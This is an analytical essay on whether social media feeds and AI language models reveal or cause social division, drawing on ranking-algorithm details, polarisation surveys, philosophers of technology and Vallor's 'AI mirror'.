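# Do social media and AI reveal society or change it? The arguments and the evidence

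## What it means to reveal a society and what it means to change it

Social media platforms and AI language models both show people a picture of society. Someone who opens a feed sees what others apparently think and how angry they are about it. A chatbot gives answers based on what it learned from an enormous quantity of human writing. When the picture is ugly, there are two competing explanations. On the revelation account, the technology mainly reveals beliefs and tendencies that people already had. On the causal account, it produces beliefs, hostility or behaviour that would not otherwise have existed, or not as much.

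Facebook, which had an interest in the revelation account, stated it clearly in July 2020. The company was being criticized for leaving up controversial posts by President Trump, and some of its advertisers had joined the critics. Nick Clegg, then its vice-president of global affairs, responded in the trade magazine AdAge with *Facebook Does Not Benefit from Hate*. Clegg (2020) wrote that platforms like Facebook "hold up a mirror to society", and that with more than 3 billion people on the company's apps, everything "good, bad and ugly" will turn up there.

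The claim that Facebook mirrors society could mean only that whatever exists in society also exists somewhere on Facebook, which is hard to doubt. But a mirror also keeps things in proportion and doesn't change what it reflects. For a feed to do the same, the people who post would have to resemble the people who don't, say what they really think, and post about as often as one another. The company would have to show their posts in the proportions in which they wrote them, and seeing the feed would have to leave everyone's opinions unchanged.

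Clegg's own article qualifies this claim by saying that Facebook must decide "where to draw the line" and that it acted against 9.6 million pieces of content in the first quarter of 2020. *Beware the Funhouse Mirror*, by the psychologist Jay Van Bavel (2026), goes much further, arguing that platforms amplify a small set of extreme voices, so a feed is nothing like a poll of a representative sample. Even if Van Bavel is entirely right that feeds give a distorted picture of society, it remains open whether that picture has changed anyone's politics.

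### How a feed decides what to show

Instagram reported that in 2016 its users saw only 30% of the posts in their feeds, so the order of the posts made a large difference to what they saw. A chronological feed shows posts from the accounts a user follows, newest first. In an algorithmic feed, a program chooses the order by predicting what the user will respond to.

The program first collects candidate posts. *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (Li and Gao, 2026) reports that the 2023 version on X, formerly Twitter, gathered about 1,500 posts for each request, roughly half of them from accounts the user followed. A learned model then estimates, for each candidate, the probability that this particular user will reply, repost, like or respond in some other measurable way, which researchers call engagement. The estimate rests mostly on past behaviour. In *Understanding Social Media Recommendation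 Algorithms* (2023), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan reduces it to the question of how users similar to this one engaged with posts similar to this one. Finally, the program multiplies each probability by a weight, adds up the products for each post and sorts the posts by the total.

Meta's *Facebook Feed AI system*, updated in June 2026, describes much the same procedure. A light model cuts the available posts to about 500, other models predict what the user will do with each one, such as click on it, and the posts with the highest "relevance score" go to the top. Meta also asks users in surveys whether a post was "worth your time" and uses the answers to predict what else they will find worthwhile.

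Predicting a reply is forecasting, as Li and Gao point out, but the company chooses how much a reply counts. In 2023 X set the weight of a reply at 13.5, a repost at 1.0 and a like at 0.5. In an invented example that counts only replies and likes, 2% of viewers would reply to a provocative post and 4% would like it, while 0.5% would reply to a pleasant photograph and 24% would like it. The provocation scores 13.5 × 0.02 + 0.5 × 0.04 = 0.29 and the photograph 13.5 × 0.005 + 0.5 × 0.24 = 0.19, so the provocation ranks first. In August 2026 X published new weights, with a reply at 5.0. If the weight on likes stayed the same, the photograph would now rank first, with 0.145 to the provocation's 0.12. The users, their tastes and the posts are the same in both cases, so the ranking depends on the company's choice of weights as well as on what users like.

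Outsiders can't necessarily read these choices off the code. *A Code-Level Audit of X* (2026) lists individual "features", such as whether an author is verified, among the building blocks of the company's 2025 system. By May 2026, X described a ranker with no hand-made features. It uses a transformer, the type of neural network behind language models, to predict what a user is likely to do next from their past likes, replies and shares. X adapted the transformer from Grok-1, a language model. In the Leibniz Institute for Media Research's *Code of X's Algorithm Published*, Gregor Wiedemann judged the newer code less transparent than it looks, because a learned model now controls the selection.

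A chronological feed isn't neutral either, because it gives the most room to whoever posts most and its contents depend on whom the user chose to follow. Meta says Facebook's "Following" option sorts posts by time, but X's tab of the same name may not. *LLM Recommenders Produce Demographic Inequality Through Content Preferences* (2026) cites a November 2025 report that X now ranks the tab by algorithm. If the report is right, this is a problem for work such as *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (2026), which treats the tab as the chronological baseline.

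A language model learns from text instead of clicks. Developers first train it to predict the next word, or piece of a word, in a huge collection of web pages, books and other documents. They then train it on example answers and on ratings of its own answers to make it behave as they want. If it repeats a prejudice, the prejudice may come from the text, from the developers' choice of which text to collect, or from what the later training rewarded. The people who write on the web, like those who post on social media, are also not a representative sample of society.

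### Revealing, selecting, amplifying, producing

A technology reveals a view when it makes visible a view that people held anyway. It selects when it shows only some of what exists, as every feed and newspaper does. It amplifies when it shows some content more often than a stated baseline. It produces a view or a behavior when fewer people, or none, would have adopted it otherwise.

"Amplify" means little without a baseline. *Lecture II* (2024), on communicative justice and the distribution of attention, gives the example of a noticeboard outside a village store. Just putting up the board amplifies anyone who pins a notice there, compared with having no board. The lecture distinguishes this passive amplification, which comes from gathering an audience, from the active amplification of distributing content to its members. For feeds, the usual baseline is chronological order. When Twitter introduced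 ranking in 2016, it kept a random 1% of users on the chronological timeline. *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter* (Huszár, Belli and colleagues, 2021) compares them with users who had ranked timelines. Its measure of amplification is 0% when both groups are equally likely to encounter a given set of posts, and 100% when users with ranked timelines are twice as likely to. The comparison is slightly imperfect because the 1% still saw posts that users with ranked timelines had shared.

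To say that a technology changed people or a society is to say that they would have been different without it. Li and Gao, for example, ask what would happen to the same content if one component of a recommender were modified. Anyone who makes this kind of claim has to specify what is being removed or modified, because comparing Facebook with and without ranking may well give a different answer from comparing the world with and without Facebook. Nobody can observe the same people or society under both conditions, so it is much harder to show that a technology changed a society than that it revealed something about it.

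Social media can also change how people behave without changing what they believe. Narayanan mentions American politicians who learned to be less civil because uncivil posts got more attention. Their conduct changed, though their opinions may not have. In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan rejects the choice between "people on Twitter are too negative" and "the Twitter algorithm rewards negativity", arguing that such patterns emerge from users and the algorithm together. That seems right, but we still need to say how much each contributes.

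### A society of 1,000 people

Suppose a platform has 1,000 users. A hundred of them hold a hostile view of some group and post about it 20 times a week. The other 900 post once a week about other things. That makes 2,000 hostile posts out of 2,900 a week. If the feed shows every post equally often, 10% of users write 69% of what everyone reads. The hostile posts are sincere, and no program has favoured them. A reader would correctly learn from the feed that some users are hostile, but would greatly overestimate how many if they judged by the share of hostile posts.

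Now the company introduces a ranking that shows hostile posts twice as often, perhaps because they draw replies. Hostile posts then make up 4,000 of every 4,900 showings, or 82%. A reader who treated the feed as an opinion poll would conclude that four in five people are hostile, when the true number is still 100 in 1,000.

Now suppose 30 of the moderates adopt the hostile view and keep posting once a week. The number of people who hold that view rises from 100 to 130, but the feed barely changes.

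| | People who hold the view | Hostile share of what the feed shows |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Equal showings for every post | 100 (10%) | 2,000 of 2,900 (69%) |
| Ranking doubles hostile posts | 100 (10%) | 4,000 of 4,900 (82%) |
| 30 moderates change their minds | 130 (13%) | 4,060 of 4,930 (82%) |

The gap between 10% and 69% comes from who posts, the rise from 69% to 82% from the ranking, and the rise from 100 to 130 from people changing their minds. Any of these can happen without the others. Someone who studied only the feed would see the effect of the ranking but not the change in people's opinions. Someone who ran only opinion surveys would see no change when the ranking began and 30 more hostile people later, but wouldn't know whether the feed was responsible, since the same 30 might have become hostile because of a recession. If 10 of them would have become hostile even with a chronological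 feed, the ranking changed the minds of 20, and if all 30 would have, it changed none.

An audit that finds amplification therefore doesn't show that the feed persuaded anyone, and a feed can still be inaccurate when an experiment finds no persuasion. Changing the ranking might also repair little. In the example, going back to showing each post equally often would reduce the hostile share only to about 70%, still far above 13%, and would not by itself reverse the change in the 30 people's views.

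### Measuring how people feel about the other side

The example stipulates how many people are hostile, but in a real country someone has to ask them. When the questions are about politics, the results are described as polarisation. *A new measure of issue polarization using k-means clustering* (Young, Ackland and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes affective polarisation, how much the main political groups dislike each other, from issue polarisation, how far people disagree about policy.

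Researchers usually measure affective polarization with a feeling thermometer. The American National Election Studies, a long-running academic survey, asks people to rate groups from 0 (coldest) to 100 (warmest), with 50 as neutral. Researchers then subtract people's rating of the opposing party from their rating of their own. The University of Arizona's *Party Attitudes* gives average ratings for 1978 of 70.7 for people's own party and 48.0 for the other, a gap of 22.7 degrees. In 2024 the averages were 70.1 and 20.6, a gap of 49.5. Practically all of the increase came from colder ratings of the opposing party.

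The series is less precise than its decimal places imply. Good Authority's *Americans’ views of the opposite party have declined even further* (2025) uses only live interviews and reports a rating of 26 for the opposing party in 2024. People who fill in the questionnaire themselves give ratings 6 to 8 points lower, presumably because they are franker without an interviewer. *Testing the Robustness of the ANES Feeling Thermometer Indicators of Affective Polarization* (Tyler and Iyengar, 2023) found that such differences in survey method had inflated the trend, but that the growth in dislike was real. The wording also changed. Until 1982 the survey asked about "Democrats" and "Republicans", and after that about the two parties, which people tend to rate lower than their members.

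Good Authority also warns against reading hatred into a low rating, and cites research suggesting that people who hear a party's name think mainly of its leaders and activists. If ratings depend on who comes to mind, a feed full of the other side's loudest members could lower them without changing anyone's position on taxes or immigration. The feed would then have caused a real change in feeling, rather than revealing one that already existed. Experimenters use the thermometer too, but they don't always ask the same question. *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2024) asked Democrats about "Republicans" and Republicans about "Democrats", on a slider inside the feed, so its readings aren't directly comparable with the recent national ones.

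A rise in issue polarisation can also mislead because of what Young and colleagues call sorting. Imagine two parties of 50 people each. In one, 30 members favour a tax and 20 oppose it; in the other, the numbers are reversed. Ten opponents of the tax leave the first party for the second, and ten supporters move the other way. Support for the tax rises from 60% to 80% in the first party and falls from 40% to 20% in the second. The gap between the parties has tripled, although nobody has changed their mind about the tax.

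Researchers study the views people hold, and whether technology changed them, through long-run surveys, natural experiments, experiments that take people off social media or alter their feeds, and studies of people who use AI. To study what the technology displays, they compare feeds with opinion surveys and test AI models against the society whose writing the models learned from. They also use network simulations to explore how what people see and what they think might affect each other.

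## Tool, mirror or cause: what philosophers of technology have argued

Philosophers and historians argued about whether technology changes society long before social media existed. They wrote about cotton mills, bicycles, bridges and television sets, but their positions were much the same as those people now take on social media and AI. Twitter's repost button is a good test of these positions. Reposting means sharing someone else's post with one's own followers, and users did this by hand for more than two years before Twitter added the button.

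### How users invented the repost

Twitter launched in 2006 without a built-in way to repost. Kooti, Yang and colleagues searched 1.7 billion public tweets to see how users got round this (*The Emergence of Conventions in Online Social Networks*, 2012). In March 2007 someone passed on news about Nokia phones and credited the source with "via". "HT", for "heard through" or "hat tip", appeared that October and "Retweet" in November. In January 2008 a user who had already tried "via" and "Retweet" shortened the second to "RT", in a post of exactly 140 characters, the most Twitter then allowed. Later that year one of the company's founders promoted a recycling symbol for the same purpose, but it was difficult to type and hardly anyone used it. Only "RT" and "via" spread widely.

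Twitter released its official retweet button in November 2009. Chris Wetherell, the developer who led the team, later described the change in BuzzFeed News' *how the retweet ruined the Internet*. Before the button, people had to copy a post, paste it and type "RT", which made them look at what they were sharing, at least for a moment. The button removed that moment. It also passed the post on unaltered, whereas someone typing "RT" could edit the text or add a remark. Users were slow to adopt the button, and *Do Retweets indicate Interest, Trust, Agreement?* (2014) cites a 2010 count in which it produced only 36% of 8.24 million retweets.

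Wetherell came to regret the button after watching Gamergate, a harassment campaign against women in the games industry that began in 2014, and compared the button to a loaded weapon in the hands of a four-year-old. But Wetherell also told BuzzFeed News, "This might be how people behave," which suggests that the fault lay with the people who pressed it.

### The neutral tool

Instrumentalism is the view that technologies are neutral means to people's ends. Instrumentalists argue that a tool does nothing until someone uses it, and that what that person does with it depends on purposes they already had. They conclude that the causes of any harm lie with the users. Reposting seems to fit this view well, because people who wanted to pass messages on went to some trouble to do so before the repost button existed, and the button made it easier.

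The French sociologist Bruno Latour attacked this view through a slogan of the National Rifle Association, the American gun lobby: "Guns don't kill people, people kill people." In *A Collective of Humans and Nonhumans*, a chapter of his 1999 book *Pandora's Hope*, Latour argues that the slogan assumes the killing would have happened anyway and the gun only made it more efficient. Suppose someone is angry and wants to injure an enemy, but isn't strong enough, and so picks up a gun. If they do only what they had planned, the gun was just a tool. But with the gun in their hand, they may find that they want to kill. Latour then attributes the action to the person and the gun combined, a "citizen-gun" with an aim the person didn't have before, rather than to either alone. He also rejects the idea that the gun controls its owner.

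This refutes the claim that people's purposes are always fixed before they pick up the tool, but it doesn't show how often a gun changes anyone's purpose. If nine out of ten killers would have used a knife instead, the slogan is mostly right about the killings. Only evidence about what people do without guns could settle whether they would have. Latour concludes that responsibility belongs to the whole combination of person and gun, which is easier to accept for causes than for blame, since it makes no sense to reproach a gun.

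The button raises the same question. Someone who dislikes a politician could always have copied out a rumour by hand, but with a button they might share it on impulse, without having planned to spread anything. Twitter also had purposes of its own, which is a further problem for the instrumentalist. It made most of its money from advertising, and advertisers got free circulation whenever people shared their posts. An instrumentalist can reply that the company is another user of the tool. That reply keeps the software neutral, but it attributes part of the cause to the platform's designers rather than its users. It therefore doesn't support the claim, which Clegg made about Facebook, that the platform only holds up a mirror.

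### Technology drives society, or society shapes technology

Technological determinists argue that technology shapes society. The political theorist Winner (1980), in *Do Artifacts Have Politics?*, describes the naive version, in which technology develops by its own internal logic and then moulds society to fit. Hard determinists hold that a given technology leaves society only one way to adapt, while soft determinists hold that it pushes society in some direction, and that laws, money and habits affect how far society goes.

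Winner's example of a hard argument is an 1872 essay by Friedrich Engels. Spinning cotton takes many operations, which have to keep pace with the steam engine, so the workers have to keep regular hours and obey whoever coordinates the work. Engels concluded that a factory would need strict authority even after a revolution had removed its owners. Advocates of solar power have made a softer argument, that small and scattered energy sources suit a democratic society better than nuclear plants do, though they don't guarantee one.

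Hard determinism explains the repost poorly, because nothing in Twitter's 2007 software obliged users to repost or the company to build a button. Soft determinism explains it better, since the 140-character limit very probably helped to produce the abbreviation "RT". BuzzFeed News claims a larger effect, describing Twitter as largely convivial before the button and saying that "all hell broke loose" afterwards. Its main evidence is that 69% of 316,669 Gamergate tweets, sent over 72 hours, were retweets. That figure shows how participants spread the campaign, but not how large it would have been if they had still had to copy and paste. Politicians and journalists also joined Twitter in large numbers after 2009, so even if the site did become nastier, their arrival could also explain the change.

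The sociologists Trevor Pinch and Wiebe Bijker made the best-known case for society's influence on technology in *The Social Construction of Facts and Artefacts* (1984). Their example was the bicycle, whose modern design, with two equal wheels, was not inevitable. In the 1870s the leading design had an enormous front wheel with the pedals attached to it. Athletic young men liked it because it was fast and somewhat dangerous, but many women and older people thought it unsafe. The two groups disagreed about what a bicycle was for, and therefore about whether this one worked. People also changed their minds about what the air-filled tyre was for. Its makers offered it as a cure for vibration, which racing cyclists didn't regard as a problem. Racers laughed at the tyre until riders using it began to beat them, and then they saw it as a way to go faster.

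Pinch and Bijker argue that technical merit can't by itself explain which design wins, because groups disagree about what counts as merit. One design comes to seem natural only when that disagreement ends. The early years of the repost closely fit this account. There were rival forms, the makers of a popular Twitter application asked people which wording they preferred, and a founder's favourite lost. But the users who invented the repost weren't typical. Kooti and colleagues found that the first thousand people to adopt each form had about a hundred times as many followers as ordinary users. And in 2009 a single company replaced this slow process with its own decision, which no bicycle maker could have done.

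Winner accepts that the social origins of technology need studying, but thinks the approach, "taken literally", implies that technical things don't matter at all. Knowing how the bicycle got its wheels explains little about what people could do once they had bicycles. Similarly, the button's origin among users is a good argument against hard determinism, but it doesn't count against the claim that the button changed how they behaved.

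### The bridges of Long Island

Winner's own claim is that artefacts can have politics. A design can settle who gets what before anyone uses it, and in that case it's a mistake to look only at the users. His famous example is the roughly 200 overpasses above the parkways of Long Island, some with as little as nine feet of clearance at the kerb. On this account, Robert Moses, the official who built much of modern New York, had them made low so that twelve-foot buses couldn't pass. Poor and black New Yorkers, who mostly relied on public transport, would then struggle to reach Moses's park at Jones Beach.

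Winner took the story from Robert Caro's 1974 biography of Moses. In *Do Politics Have Artefacts?*, Joerges (1999) found that it rested on two interviews, at least one of which recalled events from almost half a century earlier. Joerges pointed out that American parkways generally barred buses and lorries anyway, and that people could reach the Long Island beaches by ordinary roads. If that's right, higher bridges would not have let more buses through.

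Later measurements support Caro, at least on what Moses intended. Planetizen's *Robert Moses, Robert Caro Back in the News* reports that the historian Thomas Campanella found the 20 original bridges and overpasses on one of Moses's parkways to be substantially lower than 20 on other parkways of the period. This doesn't answer Joerges's point about the effect, because the ban kept buses out whatever the height of the bridges. *Path Dependence* (Ein Habar, 2023) quotes one of Moses's engineers on why the height might still matter. He said that a legislature can change a law, but nobody can change a bridge once it's up. The bridges may therefore have made no difference while the ban lasted, but they could have made a great difference if it had been lifted.

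Joerges's article also traces how the story changed as scholars, including Winner, retold it. In the preface to the second edition of *The whale and the reactor*, Winner (2020) puts the bridges over the Long Island Expressway, which is a different road.

Another example in Winner's essay doesn't depend on what one official privately intended. In the 1960s and 1970s California's tomato growers adopted a mechanical harvester that cost more than $50,000 and saved them five to seven dollars a ton. Only large farms could make it pay. The number of growers fell from about 4,000 in the early 1960s to about 600 in 1973, while the harvest grew, and by the late 1970s the industry had lost an estimated 32,000 jobs. Nobody seems to have planned this. The machine wasn't the only cause, because growers had a new reason to want it after 1964, when the United States ended the programme that had supplied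 them with Mexican labourers. But it's hard to believe that so many small growers would have left the industry so quickly without the harvester.

The historian Melvin Kranzberg summed up cases like these in 1986 in a "first law": "Technology is neither good nor bad; nor is it neutral." He meant that a technology often has consequences well beyond its purpose, and that these vary with the circumstances. The pesticide DDT, for example, alarmed ecologists in rich countries while it was saving people from malaria in India. Similarly, the button's developers used to talk about how quickly people could spread the news of an earthquake. The law is a useful warning against both instrumentalism and blanket verdicts, but it is so loose that almost any outcome would fit it.

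Winner argues that people have the most freedom when they first introduce a technology, and lose it as equipment, investment and habit build up around the early choices. Removing the retweet button in 2019, for example, would not have brought back the Twitter of 2008. Wetherell's later views support this. Despite regretting the button, Wetherell didn't want platforms to remove it, partly because people would then pay users with large audiences to spread their messages.

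### Raymond Williams on television

The Welsh critic Raymond Williams came closest to the present dispute in *Television: Technology and Cultural Form* (1974), which lists nine things people might mean when they say that television has altered our world. In five of them, television emerges from scientific research and then changes society, for instance by displacing older media or altering family life. Williams called this group technological determinism, and the claim that social media caused today's hostility belongs in it. In the remaining four, society is changing for other reasons and television is only the available means. Without television, on these views, people would have been just as passive or as easily manipulated in some other way. Williams called this group "symptomatic technology", and it covers the claim that social media is a symptom of existing divisions.

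Williams thought both views wrongly treat an invention as an accidental product of research, which then either transforms society or is there for society to use. Television grew out of work on electricity, telegraphy, photography, film and radio, and the people who paid for that work had particular uses in mind. Railways and businesses, for example, needed to send messages quickly over long distances. People foresaw television as a system decades before anyone could build one.

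By the 1920s there was also a social need for broadcasting. More people lived in small private households, away from their relatives and their work, and depended on news and decisions from elsewhere. Williams called this way of life "mobile privatisation". A set in the living room suited it, and manufacturers sold the sets before anyone had much idea of what to broadcast. Society had therefore changed before television arrived, contrary to determinism. But television was more than a symptom of that change, because its developers built particular purposes into it, and other purposes would have led to other systems.

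To show that the technology didn't determine how it was used, Williams compared a week of programmes in March 1973 on five British and Californian channels. The public and commercial channels offered quite different mixes of news, drama and education using the same kind of equipment. But Williams thought television did change its viewers. One night in Miami, Williams watched a film that the station kept interrupting with advertisements and trailers for other films, and had trouble telling where one thing ended and the next began. Williams called this "flow". Companies planned an evening as a continuous sequence to keep people watching, and this new experience of watching depended on both the technology and the companies.

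Williams wanted to weaken the idea that technology determines things, but not abandon it. He took determination to mean "the setting of limits and the exertion of pressures", within which people still act in various ways. He was arguing against Marshall McLuhan, the Canadian theorist who held that a medium matters more than anything it carries. Williams replied that if a medium has the same effects whoever controls it, there's no point in arguing about who should control it.

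The weak point of this argument is the appeal to need. Once a technology has succeeded, it's easy to find some need that it met, and harder to say what would have counted against the claim. The repost is a better case than television because the hand-typed retweets are a record of the need from before the button existed. Users had shown that they wanted to pass posts on with credit to the author, but not that they needed to do it without a moment's thought. The company's solution added that, so one would look for the pressure there. Williams offers no way to measure that pressure, though, and had little patience with researchers who tried to isolate the effects of television from everything around it.

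### What a design makes easy

The idea of affordances makes such pressures easier to study. The psychologist James Gibson coined the word for what an environment offers a particular animal. A ledge at an adult's knee height, for example, affords sitting to the adult but not to a baby. In 2001 the sociologist Ian Hutchby applied the idea to the dispute between determinists and social constructionists. He argued that an object's properties limit what people can do with it, whatever they believe about it, but don't determine what they will do. In *How Artifacts Afford* (2020), Jenny Davis added degrees of affordance, in which an object can refuse, discourage, allow, encourage or demand an action. The degree also depends on who the user is.

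In Latour's speed bump example, as FutureLearn summarises it, a driver who should slow down to avoid endangering people does so to protect the car's suspension instead. The bump changes how people drive without making them more considerate.

In these terms, Twitter allowed reposting in 2008 and encouraged it from 2009. Someone can test that claim by changing the design while the users stay the same. Twitter did something like this shortly before the American election of 2020, when it changed the button so that people were first prompted to add a comment. The company reported that December that sharing had fallen by 20%. It had also hoped for more thoughtful sharing, but people still chose what to write, and Twitter concluded that the change hadn't achieved this because 45% of the comments they added were a single word of approval. Twitter changed several other things around the same time,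 and an election is not a normal period, so the 20% is only a rough estimate of the prompt's effect. But the extra step does seem to have stopped a good deal of sharing, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that people only used the button to do what they had already decided to do.

One could list an object's affordances forever, because almost every object lets somebody do almost anything. The concept is useful only for comparing things, such as one button with another.

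### Vallor's mirror

Latour wrote of the car seat belt, "The object does not reflect the social. It does more." The philosopher Shannon Vallor thinks that AI does reflect the social, and that this is the problem with it. In *The AI Mirror*, Vallor (2024) argues that today's systems show only where people have already been, as recorded in the data. The argument applies to systems built from records of human speech, writing, images and decisions, which all come from the past and cover some people much better than others. Since these systems extend the patterns in the records, a society that relies on them to understand itself or make decisions will tend to repeat a selected part of its own history.

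Vallor explained the mirror comparison in an interview with Gordon (2024) for Nonprofit Quarterly. She likened training data to the light that falls on a mirror, which can't reflect light that falls outside its edge. The data overrepresent men, English speakers, the wealthy and the Global North, and leave out billions of people almost entirely. Developers also choose what their system will magnify or leave out, just as a manufacturer can make a mirror that magnifies or distorts. In one American hospital system, developers used expected spending as a stand-in for medical need, and their algorithm ranked white patients above sicker black patients. The spending figures did reflect American society, but the developers chose to treat them as a measure of illness. Vallor doesn't apply the metaphor to AI such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins and reflects nothing about people.

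So far this is a revelation account with a strong warning about selection, but Vallor also thinks the mirror changes the person looking into it. Vallor follows Aristotle in holding that people become honest or kind by practice. Someone who lets a program write their email replies no longer stops to ask whether a reply is honest or kind, and may in time lose the habit of asking. The book compares such users to Narcissus, who fell in love with his own reflection and couldn't leave it. This second claim is causal, so it needs evidence about what happens to people who use AI, which the training data can't provide.

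Reviewers have liked the mirror metaphor but questioned how far it applies. Smith and Bakiner (2025), in a review also titled *The AI Mirror*, suggest that some readers will wonder whether it explains as much as Vallor intends. They quote Vallor's statement that "all technologies are mirrors", which makes it harder to see what is special about AI, though the book's answer is that AI amplifies the values it reflects. Fernandez (2025), in *Book Review*, objects more specifically that a hand mirror shows people themselves, whereas a language model shows them a much wider society and lets them learn about things well beyond their own minds. That weakens the comparison with Narcissus, although Fernandez agrees that chatbots which give way whenever a user insists can feed vanity. Lee (2025), in *Jaehoon Lee reviews The AI Mirror*, praises the metaphor for capturing a loop in which people train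 AI and AI then trains people. The loop is real, but a mirror is an odd comparison for it, because what a mirror shows doesn't depend on what it showed before.

AI often learns from material that has already passed through other technologies. For its 2019 language model GPT-2, OpenAI collected web pages linked in posts on the discussion site Reddit that had earned at least three points from other users' votes. GPT-2 therefore learned from what Reddit's users chose to share and reward through the system Reddit had designed. If sharing buttons and votes change what people write and pass on, a model that reflects the result reflects a society that earlier technology has already changed.

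The mirror metaphor fits least well when AI systems act as agents. Someone gives an agent a goal, and it takes many steps on its own, such as searching the web, running code or sending messages. Developers now train models partly by having them attempt problems in mathematics and programming and rewarding the attempts that succeed, so a model can find solutions that nobody had written down. Vallor told Gordon that these systems can only find the patterns of the past and use them to make predictions, which is no longer a good description. Vallor's point holds up better for questions without a checkable answer, such as which job applicant looks promising, because there a model still depends heavily on past human judgements.

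A mirror has no effect until someone looks into it and acts on what they see. Vallor's own examples include an Amazon recruiting program that marked down applications containing the word "women's". The mirror metaphor explains where the program's prejudice came from, but it doesn't account for what happens if a company lets such a program reject applicants by itself. Those applicants lose the job even if nobody examines the program's output.

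## The dispute over social media and democracy

In April 2022, the social psychologist Jonathan Haidt repeated Wetherell's comparison of the retweet button to a loaded weapon in an Atlantic essay, "Why the Past 10 Years of American Life Have Been Uniquely Stupid". He thought darts were a better comparison than bullets, because a cruel tweet hurts people without killing them. In a passage that readers discussed under the heading *Structural Stupidity* (2022), he wrote that Facebook and Twitter had handed out roughly a billion dart guns between 2009 and 2012.

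The essay became a leading statement of the causal account. The philosopher Dan Williams disagrees and thinks social media mostly exposed opinions that people already held. The political scientist Henry Farrell thinks both sides focus too much on what individuals believe, because the main damage is to people's sense of what others believe.

### The case that platforms did the damage

Haidt argues that design changes the platforms made between 2009 and 2012 made posts much easier to pass on, so rumours spread faster and anyone could attack anyone. In his account, most users had no wish to attack others, but the far right, the far left and trolls did, and they frightened other people into silence. Haidt called one result "structural stupidity", meaning roughly that institutions make foolish decisions when the people who would have objected keep quiet. Little of this requires anyone to change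 their mind. A university whose moderate staff stopped speaking up could behave quite differently even if its staff all held the same opinions as before.

In *Yes, Social Media Really Is Undermining Democracy* (2022), a reply to critics, Haidt accepted that social media may not be the primary cause of polarisation, but called it an important cause that people can do something about.

The psychologist Stephan Lewandowsky emphasizes the business model more. Lewandowsky and Pomerantsev (2021), in *Technology and democracy*, start from the fact that platforms earn more from advertising the longer people stay. People pay most attention to negative or awe-inspiring news, and they prefer to share messages in moral and emotional language. Someone who invents a story can make it as outrageous as they like, which gives false stories an advantage over true ones. Newspapers always knew that violent stories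 sell, but they couldn't measure each reader's reaction to each article and adjust the next day's paper. Lewandowsky and Pomerantsev compare the result to junk food placed strategically in a supermarket, which satisfies people's cravings and makes them fat.

They also argue that the quantity of material shortens public attention, which lets politicians escape the consequences of their actions. The most popular hashtags on Twitter stayed popular for 17.5 hours in 2013 and 11.9 hours in 2016. In September 2019 Britain's Supreme Court ruled that Boris Johnson had suspended Parliament unlawfully. Public interest, measured by Google searches, fell by 93% within five days, and Johnson won an election easily a few months later. These figures would be more persuasive with a comparison from before social media, since public interest in constitutional law presumably faded quickly then too.

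Lewandowsky doesn't think the effects are all bad. The same article describes an experiment in Bosnia and Herzegovina in which people who kept using Facebook thought better of other ethnic groups than people who gave it up. He also co-wrote *A systematic review of worldwide causal and correlational evidence on digital media* (Lorenz-Spreen, Oswald and colleagues, 2022), which covers 496 articles. *Is the global decline in democracy linked to social media?*, the team's summary for the University of Western Australia, reports links between social media and more political engagement, but also more polarisation, populism and distrust of institutions. The team gave more weight to studies that could establish causes, but most studies in this field can't.

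### The case that platforms revealed what was there

Williams set out the opposite view in an October 2025 essay that Public Seminar republished. He argues that until recently, editors, broadcasters and other educated professionals decided what could reach a large audience, and they excluded many popular opinions, often for good reason. Social media removed these gatekeepers. Liberal professionals then came across conspiracy theories and bigotry that their own newspapers had shielded them from, and assumed the platforms had created them. Williams opposes populism and finds it alarming, and he worries that democracy itself may be the problem.

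Williams's argument has forerunners. Martin Gurri argues in *The Revolt of the Public* that the digital age broke the elites' monopoly on information and exposed their failures and hypocrisies, which fuelled a backlash against them. Williams is concerned instead with what everyone learned about the public. Gurri's version is also plainly causal, because people became angrier after learning something new. The journalist Joseph Bernstein came closer to Williams by asking, "what if the people believe crazy things, and now everyone knows it?" He complained that the fuss about algorithms had turned this large question about democracy into a technical negotiation between companies, think tanks and universities.

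Williams gives most of his evidence in another essay, *Scapegoating the Algorithm*. Together, the two essays make an argument with four premises, each of which faces a serious objection.

1. Gatekeepers kept popular views out of mainstream discussion. Williams cites research by Laurenz Guenther showing that European voters are far more conservative than their representatives on subjects such as immigration and crime. The average voter is as far from the average member of parliament as the average conservative member is from the average socialist one. In America, however, conservative views had mass outlets long before Facebook. Williams himself recounts that the Reagan administration stopped requiring broadcasters to treat controversial subjects without bias in 1987, that Rush Limbaugh's radio show went national the next year, and that Fox News followed in the 1990s. If the gates were already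 half open, social media had less to reveal. Williams could reply that Fox News has editors too, and that they would turn away much of what appears on X. But that limits the argument to the most extreme views, and Guenther's research doesn't show that those are popular.

2. The views were already widespread. The political scientist Joe Uscinski and colleagues looked for a rise in conspiracy thinking in four separate analyses and found no systematic evidence of one. But a general tendency to suspect conspiracies isn't the same as a particular belief. More than 60% of Republicans think Joe Biden's presidency was illegitimate, which nobody could have thought before 2020. Williams says that an intensive campaign by Donald Trump and other Republican leaders supported this belief, so he accepts that persuasion can matter. The tendency was certainly there, since 30–40% of liberal voters also suspect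 fraud when their side loses. Something still has to account for the difference between 30–40% and more than 60%, and social media could be part of it.

3. Platforms mostly give people what they already want. Williams points out that propaganda usually fails when it contradicts what its audience believes, and that people choose much of what they see. He quotes the social scientist Sacha Altay, who says people don't fall into rabbit holes but "jump in and dig". The trouble is that what people want, in this argument, means what they respond to, and the company chooses how much each kind of response counts. Williams also cites a finding that false and inflammatory material reaches mainly a narrow fringe who look for it. That is good evidence against mass persuasion, but it's awkward for someone who also says that the worst material on social media is there because it's popular.

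4. If platforms were a major cause, trends and experiments would show it. Williams notes that polarisation rose most among older Americans, who use social media least, and that it fell in some countries where social media spread. Large experiments on Facebook and Instagram around the 2020 election found little or no effect on political attitudes. Republicans and Democrats also use the same platforms, yet he thinks the worst problems are on the right. But someone who leaves Facebook for six weeks still lives among politicians, journalists and friends who haven't left, and Williams concedes that nobody can test what would happen without the platforms altogether. Nor are all the experiments on his side. Becker (2025), in *Algorithms Shift Polarization. Why Does Policy Still Miss the Real Problem?*, describes a later one on X as some of the clearest evidence so far that algorithms affect political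 hostility.

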